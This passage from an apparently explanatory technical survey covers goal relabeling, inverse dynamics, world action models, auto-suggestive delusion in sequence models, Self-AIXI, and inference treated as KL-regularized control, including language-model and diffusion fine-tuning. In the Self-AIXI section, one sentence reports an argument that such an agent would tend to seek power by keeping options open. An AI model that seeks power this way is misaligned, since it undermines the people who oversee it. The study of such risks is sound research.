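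Without log Z, relabeling would assign nearly everything to the easiest task. Suppose there are only two possible trajectories. The first has a return of 10 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, and the second has a return of 9 on task 1 and 3 on task 2. Both have higher returns on task 1, so relabeling by return alone would assign both to it. Log Z is 10.3 for task 1 and 3.1 for task 2. Subtracting it from the second trajectory's returns gives −1.3 on task 1 and −0.1 on task 2, so that trajectory more probably belongs to task 2.

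The inferred goal is only as sensible as the reward function used to infer it. The reward in ordinary goal relabeling does not depend on how long the agent takes, so the roundabout route from E to F counts as a perfect demonstration of how to reach F.

### Learning from the miss as well

Learning values avoids this problem, because a value can reflect the length of the route. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that Q-learning outperformed imitation when both used relabeled data. Adding an imitation loss to Q-learning made it worse, since many of the relabeled actions were poor. Imitation helped only when restricted to actions that, according to the learned values, brought the agent closer to its goal. They also explain why rewards of −1 and 0 work better in practice than 0 and 1. With rewards of −1 and 0,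 the value estimates the negative of the number of steps still needed, which is meaningful even in continuous spaces where the agent never hits a goal exactly.

Imitation also discards the information that the agent failed to reach its assigned goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) trains on each episode in two ways. It imitates the episode as a route to the states it reached, and if the final state was far from the original goal, it lowers the estimated chance that the episode's actions lead to that goal. A second network learns from the agent's own movements which states are close to each other, so nobody has to supply a measure of distance. The method matched or outperformed leading methods based on GCSL and HER on the paper's tasks. It can still lower the estimates for good actions because of later mistakes, since it evaluates every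 action by the same final state, although it gives earlier actions less weight.

*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Q-learning and adds two influences on the policy. One is ordinary imitation of relabeled actions. The other draws the policy toward the actions it would take for previously visited goals, which provides actions to try when the agent has never reached the current goal from its present state. This assumes that states satisfying the same goal are about equally good starting points for other goals.

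A grid square is easy to use as a new goal, but relabeling an attempt by a robot that follows spoken or written instructions requires a new instruction. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to write it. They fine-tune models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Their baseline, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at an instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the robot learns nothing from them.

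In such cases, the vision-language model uses a video of one failed attempt to generate a new instruction that matches what the robot did. For example, if the robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there, the new instruction is to put the tape in the bowl. The model can also reject the attempt as meaningless. Otherwise, it scores all the attempts in the group on the new instruction, and training continues with GRPO on both the original and new instructions.

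On simulated tasks that differed from the robot's demonstrations, this method matched GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps instead of about 30. On a physical robot arm, it raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. The robot made these attempts while following a different instruction, so the updates need a correction. An exact correction multiplies together the probability ratios for all the steps so far, and the median product was about two trillionths. Xu and colleagues instead correct each step separately, which introduces some bias but keeps the updates usable.

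### Inferring actions from changes of state

If the goal is the very next state s′, the imitator's formula becomes

p(a|s,s′) ∝ β(a|s) × p(s′|s,a),

which is an inverse dynamics model. A single step leaves no room for a detour. If only one action leads from s to s′, the behavior policy no longer matters, so even a clumsy player's log can teach the model which action causes which change.

An inverse dynamics model can infer the actions missing from a recording. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the agent learns an inverse dynamics model from its own experience, uses it to infer the actions in demonstrations that show only states, and imitates those actions. Video PreTraining, by Baker and colleagues (2022), applied the idea to the video game Minecraft. According to *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026), they trained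 the inverse dynamics model on contractors' games with recorded actions, used it to label gameplay videos from the internet, and trained a policy on the labeled videos. Other researchers have since done the same for driving and for agents that operate computers.

UniPi, by Du and colleagues (2023), belongs to a family of methods that use an inverse dynamics model while the agent is acting. A diffusion model generates images of the future from a description of the task, and the inverse dynamics model infers the actions that would lead from one image to the next. Both approaches rest on the same identity:

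π(a|s) = Σ p(s′|s) · p(a|s,s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models* shows that labeling videos and pairing a video model with an inverse dynamics model produce the same policy in a limiting case. Labeling amortizes the calculation during training, while the two-part controller forecasts afresh each time it acts.

### When a forecast saves demonstrations

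The identity holds exactly, so it is not obvious why a two-part controller would outperform a network that predicts the action directly. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, attribute the advantage to a trade-off. Knowing the next state makes the action easier to predict, but the forecast of that state may be wrong.

They measure the benefit by how much the expected action varies across possible future states. Suppose demonstrators at a fork steer left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. A direct imitator that minimizes squared error steers straight ahead (0), with an average squared error of 1. An inverse dynamics model that is given the next position makes no error, so the benefit is 1. If the demonstrators always steer left, the benefit is 0. At run time nobody knows which way a demonstrator would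 have gone, but the forecaster only has to pick one of the two futures for the controller to steer toward.

Schäfer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the two-part controller needs no more demonstrations than direct imitation if the extra squared bias from the forecast is no larger than this benefit. This simple version of the condition assumes both methods are otherwise about equally biased and their bias changes little with the quantity they estimate. The proof covers policies that output a single action, but Schäfer and colleagues expect the same trade-off in richer policies. In the conference version of their paper, they add that forecasting also introduces variance.

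They tested the theory with human demonstrations of four two-dimensional navigation tasks. The table gives the ratio of the number of demonstrations direct imitation needed to the number the two-part controller needed, at three levels of performance relative to the best attainable.

| Task | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Zigzag | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
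| Multiple rooms | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

With enough demonstrations, both methods reached at least 95% of the goals, so the two-part controller's advantage was mainly that it needed less data. Its inverse dynamics model attended to the forecast only near the goals, where the human players' actions varied most. The forecast's accuracy also mattered. In one comparison, demonstrations from a planning program were easier to forecast than human ones, and the two-part controller needed only a fifth as many of them to reach 90% of the goals.

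In a modern three-dimensional video game, the task was a 36-second tour with eleven milestones. The two-part controller reached 87% of the milestones after 15 demonstrations, while direct imitation reached 81% after 25. The forecaster only looked up what came next at the same point in time in a single recorded demonstration. This was enough for a fixed tour, but it would not be enough if the right next state depended on what happened during the task.

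### World action models

*EVO-WAM* (2026) defines a world action model as one that samples future video and robot actions from a single distribution, given what the robot has seen, the robot's state and an instruction. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) distinguishes cascaded designs, in which a separate inverse dynamics model infers the actions from generated frames, from joint designs, in which one network outputs both frames and actions. It reports a shift toward joint designs. Training a joint design to predict video also adjusts the weights that produce the actions, whereas in a cascaded design the inverse dynamics model only receives the predicted frames.

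One joint model can be used in several ways. Unified World Models, a 2025 system that *HWAM* (2026) describes, uses diffusion with separate noise levels for video and actions. If the actions are clean and the future video is pure noise, the network fills in the video, acting as a world model. If the video is clean and the actions are noise, it infers the actions, acting as an inverse dynamics model. It can also generate actions while ignoring the future video, as a policy does, or generate video alone.

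Motus, another such system, switches between these roles too. *Motus* (2025) reports that, in tests on 100 samples of simulated robot data, the system inferred actions more accurately than models trained only for inverse dynamics. It also performed competitively when it predicted actions without video.

Many world action models can choose a robot's actions without first generating a prediction of the future. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of GR-1, which learns from predicting video but needs only its action output at run time. Fast-WAM also skips the video, which avoids the computation needed to generate frames through repeated denoising. Seer infers its actions from future states, so it must predict them first. Cosmos Policy also predicts the outcome's value and uses its predictions to compare candidate actions. Robots with similar training can therefore differ in whether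 they predict the future before acting and whether they compare alternatives.

### Control without explicit search

UniPi and the joint models that don't compare candidates show that a forecast of desirable futures and an action decoder together form a controller that doesn't search over actions. The training data or the instruction makes the predicted futures desirable. For example, a model trained on videos of people cooking well predicts what a good cook would do next, based on the choices those people made, and the decoder moves the robot's arms to match.

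Leaving actions out of a video model's training data therefore does little to prevent its use as a controller. Anyone with a modest log of a robot's movements can train the missing decoder separately. Neither the video model nor the decoder searches, so the crude criterion for telling tools from agents would count both as tools, along with the robot they control.

The controller inherits the weaknesses of its forecast. Suppose the forecaster predicts the next state given eventual success, and success depends on the action only through that state. Combining the forecast with an inverse dynamics model then gives exactly the success-conditioned policy, including its reliance on luck. At the commuter's level crossing, the forecast could show the barrier up, but the inverse dynamics model has no action that raises it.

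Some systems forecast a subgoal and then search for actions that reach it. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict the next subgoal from successful demonstrations, without using their actions. It then uses a separate world model to search for an action sequence that reaches the subgoal within 25 steps. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the world model alone succeeded in 95% of episodes when the goal was 25 steps away, but in only 4% when it was 75 steps away. Adding subgoals forecast by a diffusion model raised success at 75 steps to 92%. A simpler forecaster reached 89% and took about 2 milliseconds per subgoal, while the search for actions took 927 milliseconds.

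## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A controller built from a sequence model typically predicts an action, carries it out, adds it to the record and conditions its next prediction on the longer record. This can go wrong even if the model fits its data perfectly. Suppose a model trained on the commuter's log, with the weather left out, picks the bicycle by sampling from her habits and then predicts the rest of the morning. It gives her an 80% chance of catching the train, when the correct figure is 65%, because it treats its own choice of the bicycle as evidence of a dry morning.

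*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error an auto-suggestive delusion. It can arise when a model learns from records of experts who acted on information missing from those records, and then acts in the experts' place.

### Prize or frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. The model's data include only which box the expert opened and what was inside, which is enough to predict the expert. The model gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

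Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random, say box 1. Conditioning on this choice as if the expert had made it gives

P(prize in 1 | box 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model is now certain of a prize, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. Treating the choice as an intervention replaces the expert's probabilities with the model's own, which are ½ wherever the prize is:

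P(prize in 1 | do(box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

When an outcome o follows an action a, the two posteriors for a hidden fact θ are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ,a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o|θ,a).

The second formula omits P(a|θ), so the model learns from the results of its actions but not from the actions themselves. If the model finds a frog in box 1, the second formula implies that the prize is in box 2. The first formula gives 0/0, because the expert never found a frog.

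A longer example shows how the error can perpetuate itself. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitating this expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. After it plays machine 3 once, its estimate for machine 3 becomes:

| Result | Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
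|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

A model that treats its own actions as evidence becomes more confident in machine 3 after playing it, even when the machine pays nothing. Playing machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and a failure divides them by only three. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The conditioning version settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In one of those, it played the same wrong machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. The intervening version was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. It uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a guess about the best machine from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if the guess were right.

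### When conditioning is harmless

Conditioning and intervening give the same result once the record includes the hidden fact, as they did when the commuter's log included the weather. If the prize's location is visible, the choice of box adds no information about it. The results are also nearly the same if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues think this happens in many practical domains.

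You cannot tell from the log alone whether this condition holds. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The log would again contain a prize every time, half in box 1 and half in box 2. In this game, though, the model would correctly predict a prize after its own choice, because the choice causes the prize to be there. The correct prediction depends on whether the prize is placed before or after the choice, so making it requires causal information as well as the joint probabilities.

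Conditioning on a goal can cause the same error because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, choosing the goal is itself an action. When the commuter asks for a morning on which she catches the train, the model treats her request as evidence of dry weather, which it isn't. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem by leaving the agent out of the probabilistic model. An action then selects which distribution of outcomes applies, rather than being a random variable from which the model could infer anything.

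### Teaching by an expert who answers "what would you have done?"

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that produces the correct predictions. It needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available during training. At each step:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out.
2. The expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The training loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action, and the program then discards the expert's answer.
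3. The environment responds to the model's action. The model predicts the response, and a second loss depends on the probability it gave to what happened.

Counterfactual teaching is the expert's signal, so named because it concerns an action nobody took. Factual teaching is the environment's signal. The model's actions come from its own predictions, not from the hidden fact, so the training data link those actions to the fact only through earlier observations. If the model can represent the solution and training finds it, its predictions equal those obtained by treating all its past actions as interventions.

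In general, recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert. If the model opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was somewhere else in that game. More recordings would have the same defect, so the model also needs assumptions about what the experts might have known. Ortega and colleagues say it is an open problem how to learn such assumptions within this kind of training.

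### Retraining on the model's own games

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can lose the delusion without an expert by retraining on its own interactions. A model that opens a box at random finds the prize half the time, so retraining on such games teaches it that opening box 1 brings a prize with probability ½, which is the interventional answer. Nobody has to reveal the hidden fact, but that fact must vary independently of the model's choices, and the data must include the real results.

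Ortega and colleagues warn that training a language model on text it generated earlier will only confirm its errors. Such text can contain the model's claims about the world without any feedback from the world.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a simulated padlock that has 15 two-way switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code and flip a switch only when it is in the wrong position, so the model learns to treat a flipped switch as correct. The model can learn the ten fixed digits but can't predict the other five. When it guesses and flips one of those five, it treats that switch as correct too.

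Researchers trained a small transformer on expert games, then fine-tuned it on games it had played, which were labeled as failures if the lock stayed shut. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probabilities that the lock had opened and the correct probabilities.

| Model | Delusion (nats) | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
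| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

If an event has a true probability of 25%, a model that is certain of it has a divergence of 1.39 nats, and a model that gives it a probability of 53% has a divergence of 0.18 nats.

The model's forecasts improved far more than its play. Flipping the five unknown switches once each passes through six of their 32 combinations, which would open the lock in 18.75% of games. Both trained models came close to that figure, so they may have been flipping each switch about once. Knowing that the lock is probably still shut helps a player only if it then tries other combinations. The experiment supports the claim that retraining corrects a model's predictions, but it gives little evidence that this improves the model's play. The expert games were still valuable, because the model trained only on random play almost never opened the lock.

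### A possible link to hallucination

Both papers suggest that auto-suggestive delusion contributes to hallucination in language models. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The people whose writing it learned from usually knew the author when they named one, so once the model has written the name, it may treat the name as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the claim with more confidence.

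This is a hypothesis. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with an invented conversation about a restaurant menu, and Douglas and colleagues leave experiments on full-scale language models to future work. Repetition alone would not confirm it, since a model could repeat a name to keep its text consistent without giving the name a higher probability of being correct. A better test would compare that probability before and after the model writes the name as a guess. If the hypothesis is right, the probability should rise most when the prompt contains little information about the answer, and fine-tuning on the model's own checked answers should reduce the rise.

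Counterfactual teaching is also harder to apply to conversation, because either party might write any given word. The model has to learn to treat the same word as an observation when the user writes it and as an intervention when the model does. With two possible words, there are eight three-word histories, but 64 if each word is also labeled with who wrote it.

### Self-AIXI

An agent can also use its own actions as evidence about itself. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It learns about its environment but does not predict its own behavior. Its world model averages over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and it plans by searching exhaustively through possible futures.

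*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this search with prediction. The agent has a second model, a weighted average over policies, that predicts its own next action. For each available action, the agent estimates the return from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates the self-model on that choice. The self-model gradually learns to predict these small improvements, so the estimates come to be based on better future behavior.

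Self-AIXI avoids auto-suggestive delusion by keeping its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. It updates the policy beliefs only on its actions and the environment beliefs only on its observations, so after picking box 1, it would still give the prize a 50% chance of being there.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI approaches zero over time. Once the self-model predicts the agent's choices accurately, maximizing over the next action no longer improves on the predicted behavior. If no single change of action can improve a policy, that policy is close to optimal, unless its weaknesses are confined to situations it avoids.

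The card game from the section on success conditioning shows why the proof needs that last condition. If the self-model predicts random play, opening with a heart wins half the time and opening with a diamond a quarter of the time, so Self-AIXI opens with a heart. If the self-model also treats each position separately, it never learns how the agent would play after a diamond, so the agent opens with a heart in every game. A self-model that assigned a probability above one third to the agent always taking the best next step would give the diamond a higher value. Catt and colleagues assume that the agent's shortfall after untried actions is not much larger than after the actions it takes, and they conjecture that this holds except in unusual cases. They also assume that the self-model's set of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy, and leave open how to construct such a set.

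Their experiments also used planning. They compared two practical approximations, both of which used Monte Carlo tree search with 500 simulations per decision. One simulated the agent's later actions at random, and the other simulated them with a learned self-model. In one run of 10,000 steps per environment, the self-model version earned more reward in three of five small environments (in a maze, 1.08 per step against −1.0) and about the same in the other two. This shows that self-prediction can make a search more efficient, but the experiments did not test an agent that looks only one step ahead.

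Replacing search with self-prediction would not necessarily make the agent safer. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that Self-AIXI would tend to seek power, because both reward maximization and curiosity lead it toward states that keep many options open.

### One model for the agent and its world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two models. Its agent considers many possible "universes", each describing how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent uses its own actions as well as its observations to update its beliefs about these universes. An action can therefore be evidence about the outside world, which is what Ortega and colleagues wanted to prevent.

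Meulemans and colleagues deliberately let an agent treat its own actions as evidence, partly because today's sequence models also estimate conditional probabilities, and partly because an agent's choice sometimes really is informative. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against what may be an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention, it gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that it treats its choice as evidence. It gives probability c to the other player being a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects cooperation half the time. Its expected payoff is then 1 + c for cooperating and 2 − c for defecting, so it cooperates if c is above one half.

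The prize-or-frog inference has the same form, but the correlation there came from an expert's knowledge and disappears when someone else chooses. Such an agent can learn the difference from experience. If it starts out giving equal weight to "my choices match the prize" and "my choices are unrelated to the prize", it expects a prize 75% of the time. Once it gets a frog, it rules out the first hypothesis, and its estimate falls to 50%. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that the agent's predictions become accurate along the history it experiences if it initially gives some weight to the true universe, including itself. The result does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes.

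An agent can choose actions with this model in several ways. The most thorough ignores the self-model and searches for the best policy over an unlimited future. The simplest, like Self-AIXI, compares the available actions and assumes that the agent will then behave as the self-model predicts. A version in between searches k steps ahead and uses the self-model for everything after that. As the self-model learns to predict the results of this search, a new k-step search that uses it plans about 2k steps ahead, and repeating the process extends planning further. Under additional assumptions, any k eventually leads to the same behavior as unlimited planning. The self-model's predictions then replace most of the search, although the agent still compares actions by their predicted results at each decision.

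These guarantees require the agent's hypotheses to include one that describes the agent itself. This is hard to arrange because adding a hypothesis can change the agent's behavior, and the changed behavior then requires another hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with idealized constructions. One is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. They report that the oracle also fills the gap in the proof for Self-AIXI.

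## Inference problems solved as control problems

Control methods can also solve inference problems. Suppose someone wants to sample from a posterior distribution, such as the distribution of reviews a language model would write, given that a classifier rates them one star. Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of any two texts, but their exact probabilities depend on a sum over all possible texts, which has too many terms to compute. One solution is to train a policy that builds each sample step by step, with a reward chosen so that the best policy produces every sample with its posterior probability.

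### The identity

Let p(x) be the prior probability of x, L(x) the probability of the evidence if x is true, and Z the overall probability of the evidence. The posterior is p\*(x) = p(x) · L(x) / Z, and taking logarithms gives

ln L(x) = ln p\*(x) − ln p(x) + ln Z.

Now take any policy that produces x with probability q(x), average both sides over q, and subtract KL(q‖p), which is the average of ln q(x) − ln p(x). The ln p(x) terms cancel, leaving

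E[ln L(x)] − KL(q‖p) = ln Z − KL(q‖p\*).

The left side is a control objective, with the log-likelihood as the reward and a penalty for departing from the prior. On the right, ln Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p\*. The policy with the highest score therefore samples from the posterior, and its score is ln Z. (The objective is the variational free energy of active inference with its sign reversed.)

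The commuter's original log, with success rates of 80% by bicycle and 50% by bus, provides a check.

| Policy | Average ln L | KL from habit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: 50% bicycle | −0.458 | 0 | −0.458 |
| Posterior: 61.5% bicycle | −0.404 | 0.027 | −0.431 |
| Always bicycle | −0.223 | 0.693 | −0.916 |

The posterior has the highest score, ln 0.65, which is the log probability of catching the train. The unrecorded weather is not a problem here because the aim is to reproduce what she did on successful mornings rather than to catch a train.

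### Fine-tuning a language model

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly maximize

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r scores a text, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy for this objective is a posterior:

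π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

This is the identity with r/β in place of ln L. If the original model gives a polite reply 30% of the time, and politeness earns a reward of 1 and rudeness 0, then at β = 0.5 the best policy is polite 76% of the time. The polite replies keep the same frequencies relative to one another. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

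Korbak and colleagues use the result to separate the choice of a target distribution from the later choice of how to sample from it. Developers can define a target by exponentiating a reward, or by giving texts with curse words a probability of zero and leaving the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Fine-tuning approximates the target by variational inference. Developers can also sample from the target without training, by filtering the original model's outputs. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation, and these need different remedies.

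The result describes the optimum, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, using an explicit KL penalty is often little different from stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. In the experiments it cites, models trained with the penalty earned more measured reward at a given distance, but no more true reward.

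### Forecasting whether a partial text will succeed

A language model writes one token at a time, but the condition usually concerns the finished text. To sample correctly, it has to apply success conditioning at each token. If ψ(s) is the probability that a partial text s will satisfy the condition when the original model finishes it, the probability of adding a token a is

p\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · ψ(s followed by a) / ψ(s).

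In the three-round card game, this rule again opens with a diamond one time in three. Although this is a poor strategy for winning, it correctly reproduces the games of random players who won.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network to estimate ψ, which they call a twist function. For a reward-based target, ψ is the expected value of exp(r/β), and its logarithm obeys the soft Bellman equation. The twist function then serves as the critic in an actor-critic algorithm, with the model that proposes tokens as the actor.

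The sampler writes many texts in parallel. After each token, it copies the partial texts whose ψ has risen and drops those whose ψ has fallen. It can also use ψ to choose tokens. Errors in ψ make the search less efficient, but the estimate of Z remains unbiased because the final weights use the true condition.

Zhao and colleagues train the network by raising its estimates for beginnings of texts that meet the condition and lowering them for beginnings that the current estimates favor. The table compares this contrastive method with three others on two tasks: writing one-star reviews that start with "I bought this", and writing 15 tokens that lead into a given ending. Each pair of numbers gives the KL divergence from sampler to target and from target to sampler.

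| Method | One-star reviews | Leading into an ending |
|---|---|---|
| Twists, contrastive training | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Twists, soft Q-learning | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimizes the first divergence of each pair, and the distributional policy gradient minimizes the second. Neither uses twists. The distributional policy gradient did best on the second task, where exact samples from the target were available for training. The models were small. These figures measure how closely each method matched its target, not the quality of the texts.

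Twists help most when the condition is rare. Zhao and colleagues also used a small story-writing model to generate stories that a classifier would rate as toxic with more than 99% confidence. Finding exact samples by trial and error could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Near-exact sampling needed orders of magnitude fewer parallel texts when the researchers used the learned twists to choose tokens, rather than only to select which texts to keep.

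### Several routes to the same object

Unlike a text written from left to right, a molecule can often be assembled in several orders. Generative flow networks, which researchers first applied to molecules in 2021, build such objects piece by piece and aim to produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. This gives a varied set of good candidates, whereas ordinary reward maximization would settle on one or a few.

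Plain entropy-regularized control gets the proportions wrong because it weights each route separately. If two molecules have equal rewards but one can be assembled in two orders and the other in only one, the first appears twice as often. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) corrects this with a backward policy, which gives the probability of each previous step when taking an object apart. The agent receives the logarithm of that probability as a reward at each step, and the logarithm of the object's reward at the end. Each route to the first molecule then has half the weight, so the two molecules appear equally often.

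Earlier work had claimed that the equivalence held only when there was a single route to each object. With the correction, it holds in general, so Tiapkin and colleagues could train these networks with standard soft reinforcement learning algorithms. They report that these algorithms were competitive with the established training methods and sometimes better. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) notes that the connection is to the entropy-regularized objective, which differs from the objective of standard reinforcement learning.

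### Steering random motion

The same idea works when a sample is a point in space. In *Path Integral Sampler*, Zhang and Chen (2021) consider a particle that starts at a fixed point and moves at random for a set time while a controller pushes it. The controller minimizes the average total of two penalties. The first is half the square of the push, added up over time. Its average equals the KL divergence between the distributions of controlled and uncontrolled paths, as in KL control. The second is ln(μ₀(x)/μ(x)), where x is the end point, μ is the target density and μ₀ is the density of end points without pushing. Under the best control, the end points follow the target exactly.

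The best push at position x and time t is the gradient of ln φ(x,t), where φ(x,t) is the average of exp(−final cost) if the controller stops pushing from then on. So ln φ is a value function, and φ is a prediction about uncontrolled motion, just as ψ is a prediction about how the original language model would finish a text.

Suppose a particle starts at 0 and, without control, its position after one unit of time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The target is an equal mixture of two such curves, centered at −3 and 3. The best push at position x is 3 · tanh(3x). It is zero at the start, when both curves are equally good destinations, so noise determines which way the particle first moves. Once the particle reaches 0.5, the push is 2.7 to the right, toward the curve centered at 3.

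For harder targets, Zhang and Chen train a neural network to choose the push, then reweight the samples to correct for its remaining errors. They tested this path integral sampler by estimating ln Z for a two-dimensional mixture of well-separated bell curves. Its typical error was 0.037 with reweighting and 0.441 without. The error was 0.466 for sequential Monte Carlo, which used about ten times as many steps, and 1.948 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that follows the gradient of the target. But the path integral sampler needs a new network for each target, and they did not compare it with more refined versions of sequential Monte Carlo. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also treats sampler design as a combination of steering and reweighting.

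### Fine-tuning an image generator

A diffusion model transforms noise into images, so developers can treat its denoising steps as the uncontrolled motion and add a push toward images with higher reward. The desired distribution is again the original one multiplied by exp(reward). *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty alone does not produce this distribution, because the controller cannot choose the random noise the model starts from.

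Suppose half of all starting noise leads to a good image 50% of the time and the other half does so 10% of the time, so 30% of images are good. Giving good images nine times their original weight relative to bad ones should make 79% of the results good. The controller can raise the two rates to 90% and 50%, which average only 70%. To reach 79%, it would have to start more often from the favorable noise. If generation adds no further noise, each start determines its image and the controller changes nothing.

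Domingo-Enrich and colleagues solve the problem by adding so much noise early in the process that the final image no longer depends on the starting noise. They prove that fine-tuning needs this "memoryless" noise schedule to give the right distribution in general. After training, the model can generate images without the extra noise.

Their training algorithm, adjoint matching, generates an image and calculates how a small change to it would affect the reward. It traces that effect back through the original model's denoising steps and trains the controller to push each step toward higher reward. The calculation omits terms that average to zero at the optimum. According to *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), this means the result is not generally the true gradient, but the optimal control stays the same.

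Adjoint matching raised a text-to-image model's prompt-matching score from 28.3 to 31.7 but lowered its diversity score from 56.5 to 37.2. The strongest earlier method, DRaFT-1, scored 31.0 for matching and 27.4 for diversity. With less than a tenth of the weight on the reward, adjoint matching scored 31.4 for matching and 43.1 for diversity, so much of the lost diversity came from the choice of target distribution.

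### Sharpening a model without training it

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from a sharpened version of the original model p, in which each complete text x has a probability proportional to p(x)^α, with α = 4 in most of their tests. Since p^α equals p · exp((α − 1) · ln p), the sharpened distribution is also the solution to a KL-regularized control problem that uses the model's own log probability as the reward instead of an external one.

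Sharpening whole texts differs from the common practice of low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model chooses one opening 44% of the time, and only one answer can follow it. It chooses another opening 56% of the time, followed by either of two equally likely answers. The three answers then have probabilities of 44%, 28% and 28%. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses the first opening 28% of the time because that opening is less common, while sharpening whole texts chooses it 75% of the time because it leads to the most probable answer.

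Computing the sharpened probabilities exactly would require summing over all possible texts, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead. It repeatedly picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities of both versions. They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and compared the results with those of the same model after training on mathematics problems with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier.

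| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Low-temperature sampling alone achieved most of the gain over the original model. Sharpened sampling added about six points on each test but generated nearly nine times as many tokens on the mathematics problems. When Karan and Du allowed several attempts per problem, sharpened sampling did better than GRPO, whose answers were less varied. The results suggest that these small models already had much of the ability that reinforcement learning brings out, but they do not show that larger training runs add nothing new. The method also depends on correct answers being probable under the original model, because it uses no other signal of correctness.

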